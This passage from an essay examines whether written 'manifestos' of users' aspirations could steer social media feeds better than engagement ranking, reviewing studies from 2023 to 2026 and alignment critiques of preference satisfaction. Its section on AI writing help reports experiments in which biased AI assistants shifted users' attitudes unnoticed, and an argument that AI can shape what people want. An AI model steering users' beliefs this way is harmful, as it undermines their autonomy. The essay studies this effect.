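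Threads, which Meta also owns, has a feature called "Dear Algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users can change their feed for three days by writing a public post that begins with those words and describes what they want to see more or less of. Anyone can repost the request to apply it to their own feed, much as Waverly's users could borrow a wave.

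Both features handle topics better than aspirations. A Threads request lasts three days, which is about right for following a basketball series or avoiding news of a television show, Meta's own examples, but too short for learning climate science. The request is also public, so a user who wants fewer posts about dieting has to let others know. Instagram's version is more private and lasts longer, but it starts from the platform's guess about the user, presumably based on what they have watched. Someone who has watched gossip all month will find it on the list and have to decide to remove it.

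These features relate to the question Beaudoin was asked on Product Hunt. Social Media Today says they are a risk for Instagram, because AI-recommended videos have driven its gains in engagement and users might choose less absorbing ones. It expects the risk to be small, since most people who say they want such controls never use them, which fits Facebook's earlier experience with ranking friends' posts. Meta also may not have had to give up much, because neither announcement mentions a change in what the ranking tries to maximize. A user who asks Instagram for climate science may still get whichever climate videos are most likely to keep them watching.

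## What research from 2023 to 2026 shows about asking people what they want

Nobody seems to have published a test of Waverly or Numeno, but since 2023 several research groups have tested ideas the products rely on. One is the claim that people would choose a different feed from the one their behaviour produces.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) came closest to testing that claim directly. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and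 answered questions about each tweet, including how angry its author sounded and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
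| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, which counts against the idea that engagement ranking serves users badly in general. The exception was politics, where the algorithm picked much angrier tweets and people wanted them less. The results therefore support Beaudoin's premise that behaviour includes lapses people regret, but mainly for political tweets. The question may have missed some regret, however, because it covered single tweets and not the time people spent reading them.

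Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from losing tweets from the other political side, and hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People whose aspirations are partisan would presumably write manifestos with the same effect.

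This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the simulated feed. The feed had few tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, so readers may have had little chance to ask for civil posts from their opponents. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores. The tie-break greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, and it never overrode a reader's ratings because it applied only to tweets the reader had rated equally.

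Saying you want to see a tweet is very different from having an aspiration. Someone may want to see an angry tweet about a politician and also want to become a calmer person, but the survey recorded only the first desire.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, got closer to aspirations by comparing people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with their general values. The study covered 715 American users and 19 values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model judged which values each post expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values people ranked lower (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and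 in a replication the Republicans' correlation was slightly positive.

Replies are the likely cause. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This fits Beaudoin's account of comments that provoked him into typing angry replies. It also suggests a simpler remedy than a manifesto, since a platform could give reposts more weight and replies less without asking users anything.

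The evidence for that remedy is thin. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. Also, someone who values nature doesn't necessarily want to read about it.

### Feeds that follow a text

A manifesto also has to work technically. Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024) built *TEARS*, a film and book recommender that represents a user's tastes as an editable summary of up to about 200 words.

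1. A language model reads up to 50 of the user's ratings and writes the summary.
2. One model turns the summary into a list of numbers, *z*<sub>text</sub>, and a standard recommender turns the ratings into another, *z*<sub>ratings</sub>. Training brings the two into line so that the system can combine them.
3. The system ranks items using *α* × *z*<sub>text</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *z*<sub>ratings</sub>. At *α* = 1 only the text counts, and at *α* = 0 only the ratings do.

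To measure accuracy, the researchers held back each user's most recent ratings and checked how high the system ranked items the user had rated four stars or higher. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and each is the best Penaloza and colleagues report for that kind of system.

| What the ranking uses | MovieLens films | Netflix films | Goodbooks books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, without a ratings model | 0.253 | 0.491 | 0.153 |
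| Text, after training alongside a ratings model | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| Ratings only (standard systems) | 0.277 | 0.540 | 0.180 |
| Text and ratings | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.181 |

Recommendations based on text alone are somewhat less accurate, and adding text to ratings improves accuracy only a little. This suggests that Beaudoin and Butler's feed would be less accurate without other data. But the test is a poor measure of a manifesto, because a system scores higher by predicting more of what a person already likes. If a user who has always given comedies five stars writes that he now wants documentaries, recommending them would lower the system's score.

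Penaloza and colleagues separately tested whether editing the summaries changes the rankings. A language model rewrote summaries to swap a user's most and least favourite genres, and the rankings shifted accordingly. Replacing one sentence with a hint at the plot of a low-ranked film moved that film up by tens of places. No real users took part, so the tests don't show whether people would write edits that improve their own recommendations.

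El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with users in *Bonsai*. The system works on the social network Bluesky and turns a written description into sources and rules that the user can edit. A language model then scores posts against the rules. Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds.

Many participants were pleased with the results. One liked being able to reply and repost without worrying about how it would change the feed. Annotators checked a sample of 14 feeds and judged 70% of posts relevant to the user's request, though 7% were posts the feed should have excluded.

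Four participants worked hard on their feeds and found it worthwhile, and five were content after a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. The participants were volunteers who already used Bluesky regularly, so the general public would probably be less patient. The study also had no control group, and the requests it quotes are mostly about topics, sources and tone rather than how people wanted to live.

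Some participants disliked seeing their wants in writing. One wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when others had to live through the conflict. Beaudoin wants people to judge their own wants, and writing them down evidently makes people do this. But someone who feels this way may leave out a want they would endorse after more thought.

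Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) found in *PILOT* that adding controls did not necessarily make a feed feel like more work. Their ten participants cared more about being able to check what the system had done and fix it. Waverly let users rewrite a wave but described no way to check how the software had applied it.

### Help with the writing

Beaudoin and Butler suggested that AI could prompt people to reflect on what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested a very similar idea with 400 Americans. Everyone first described a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and qualities such as tone. The other half wrote a second description using a short list of the same points. Each person then compared the feeds built from their first and second attempts.

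| | After the AI interview | After written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

The written guidance made no reliable difference, but the interview did. It often caught something obvious the person had left out. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was (northeast Ohio). The interview took longer than writing alone, yet people found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating. This weakens the objection that a manifesto is too much work, though these participants were paid $11 for about 40 minutes. Nobody used the feeds day to day or compared them with an engagement-based one. Some people who preferred their first feed found the new one repetitive.

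People who had been interviewed also rated the feed from their own first description lower than people in the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made the interviewed group think harder about what they wanted. The questions could also have changed what they wanted, and there is no way to tell from the ratings which happened.

Other experiments show that AI can change people's opinions as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one answer, and it shifted both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

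Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool suggested text that favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

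Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. If aspirations shift in the same way, letting users delete an assistant's suggestions for their manifesto would not be enough to protect them. One possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and evaluate the ones on the screen instead. This may not matter much for an essay on social media, but a manifesto is useful only if its ideas come from the writer.

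These assistants were biased on purpose, and people may hold firmer views about their own lives than about the death penalty. But people sometimes have no preference until someone asks for one, as Slovic observed, and a suggestion could then influence them more. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with personal goals. Until someone does, an AI that asks questions seems safer than one that drafts sentences, though questions can carry suggestions too. For example, Popowski's interviewer asked one person whether posts should avoid "sensational claims", which is hard to say no to.

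A product could also have people write a first version alone, as Popowski's participants did, and later show them what had changed. This would let them see the influence but might not undo it, given how little the warnings helped Williams-Ceci's participants.

### Whether preferences are the right target

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that giving people what they want is a doubtful goal for AI in general if AI can shape what they want. A system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could do well by respecting people or by teaching them to want what it provides.

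In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences of any kind as the basic target of alignment. One reason is that preferences leave out most of what matters about values. If someone prefers one article to another, a system can't infer from that alone whether they found it truer, kinder or just shorter. People also can't always compare their options, as a single ranking assumes they can. Someone choosing between a career and more time with their children may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider preferences useful evidence about values, but they argue that a system shouldn't treat preferences as final, because people construct them from their values to suit the situation.

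Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. For a reading feed, the nearest existing role may be a librarian. A good librarian asks what readers are looking for, but also won't present a rumour as news or use a reader's weakness for gossip to keep them there longer. Popowski's interview draws on the way librarians question people, treating the first request as provisional.

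A defender of aspirations could answer that much of this criticism doesn't apply to a manifesto. A statement like "I want to understand climate science well enough to explain it to my daughter" gives a reason rather than a ranking of options, and a manifesto can include it alongside a conflicting aim. The defender could add that any sensible standard for a feed would require asking users about their aims, so written aspirations would have a place within the role.

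This answer is good unless someone's aspiration conflicts with the role. A feed that follows readers' manifestos would also follow a partisan one, while a librarian might insist on including some accurate reporting from other sources. The defender then has to accept the reader's choice or let other people limit it. Milli's tie-break avoids this problem only because it never overrules a preference.

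*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) extends Sen's criticism of economists to software, questioning whether satisfying preferences can justify recommenders at all. The usual justification is that a recommender estimates what users prefer and so recommends things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the recommender field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic ideas that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted.

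A manifesto may be better evidence than clicks of what a person prefers, but someone who gets the climate articles they sincerely asked for could still end up more anxious and no better informed. Beaudoin could try to show that people are better off after some months with such a feed, which none of these studies measured. Or he could argue that people have a right to control the software that directs their attention, whether or not it makes them happier. The second argument needs much less evidence, but he would have to give up the promise that the feed will do people good.

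OpenAI has adopted a mixed position for its own models. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which revises its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In OpenAI's view, instructions are usually the clearest signal of what matters to someone, but the models should also consider earlier conversations and stored memories. They must stay within limits set by OpenAI and by the developers who build on its models. These limits resemble Zhi-Xuan's role standards, except that a company writes them. Mowshowitz (2026),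 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one.

Like Beaudoin's approach, OpenAI's looks past behaviour to what people value, but the two could differ when an instruction conflicts with an aspiration. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she wants to stop reading gossip at night, then asks it for celebrity news at 11 p.m. one day in June. An assistant that treats her latest instruction as the clearest signal would probably give her the news, while a feed that followed her manifesto would still put the climate article first. She may be having a lapse or may have changed her mind since March, and the assistant can ask her which it is before it answers.
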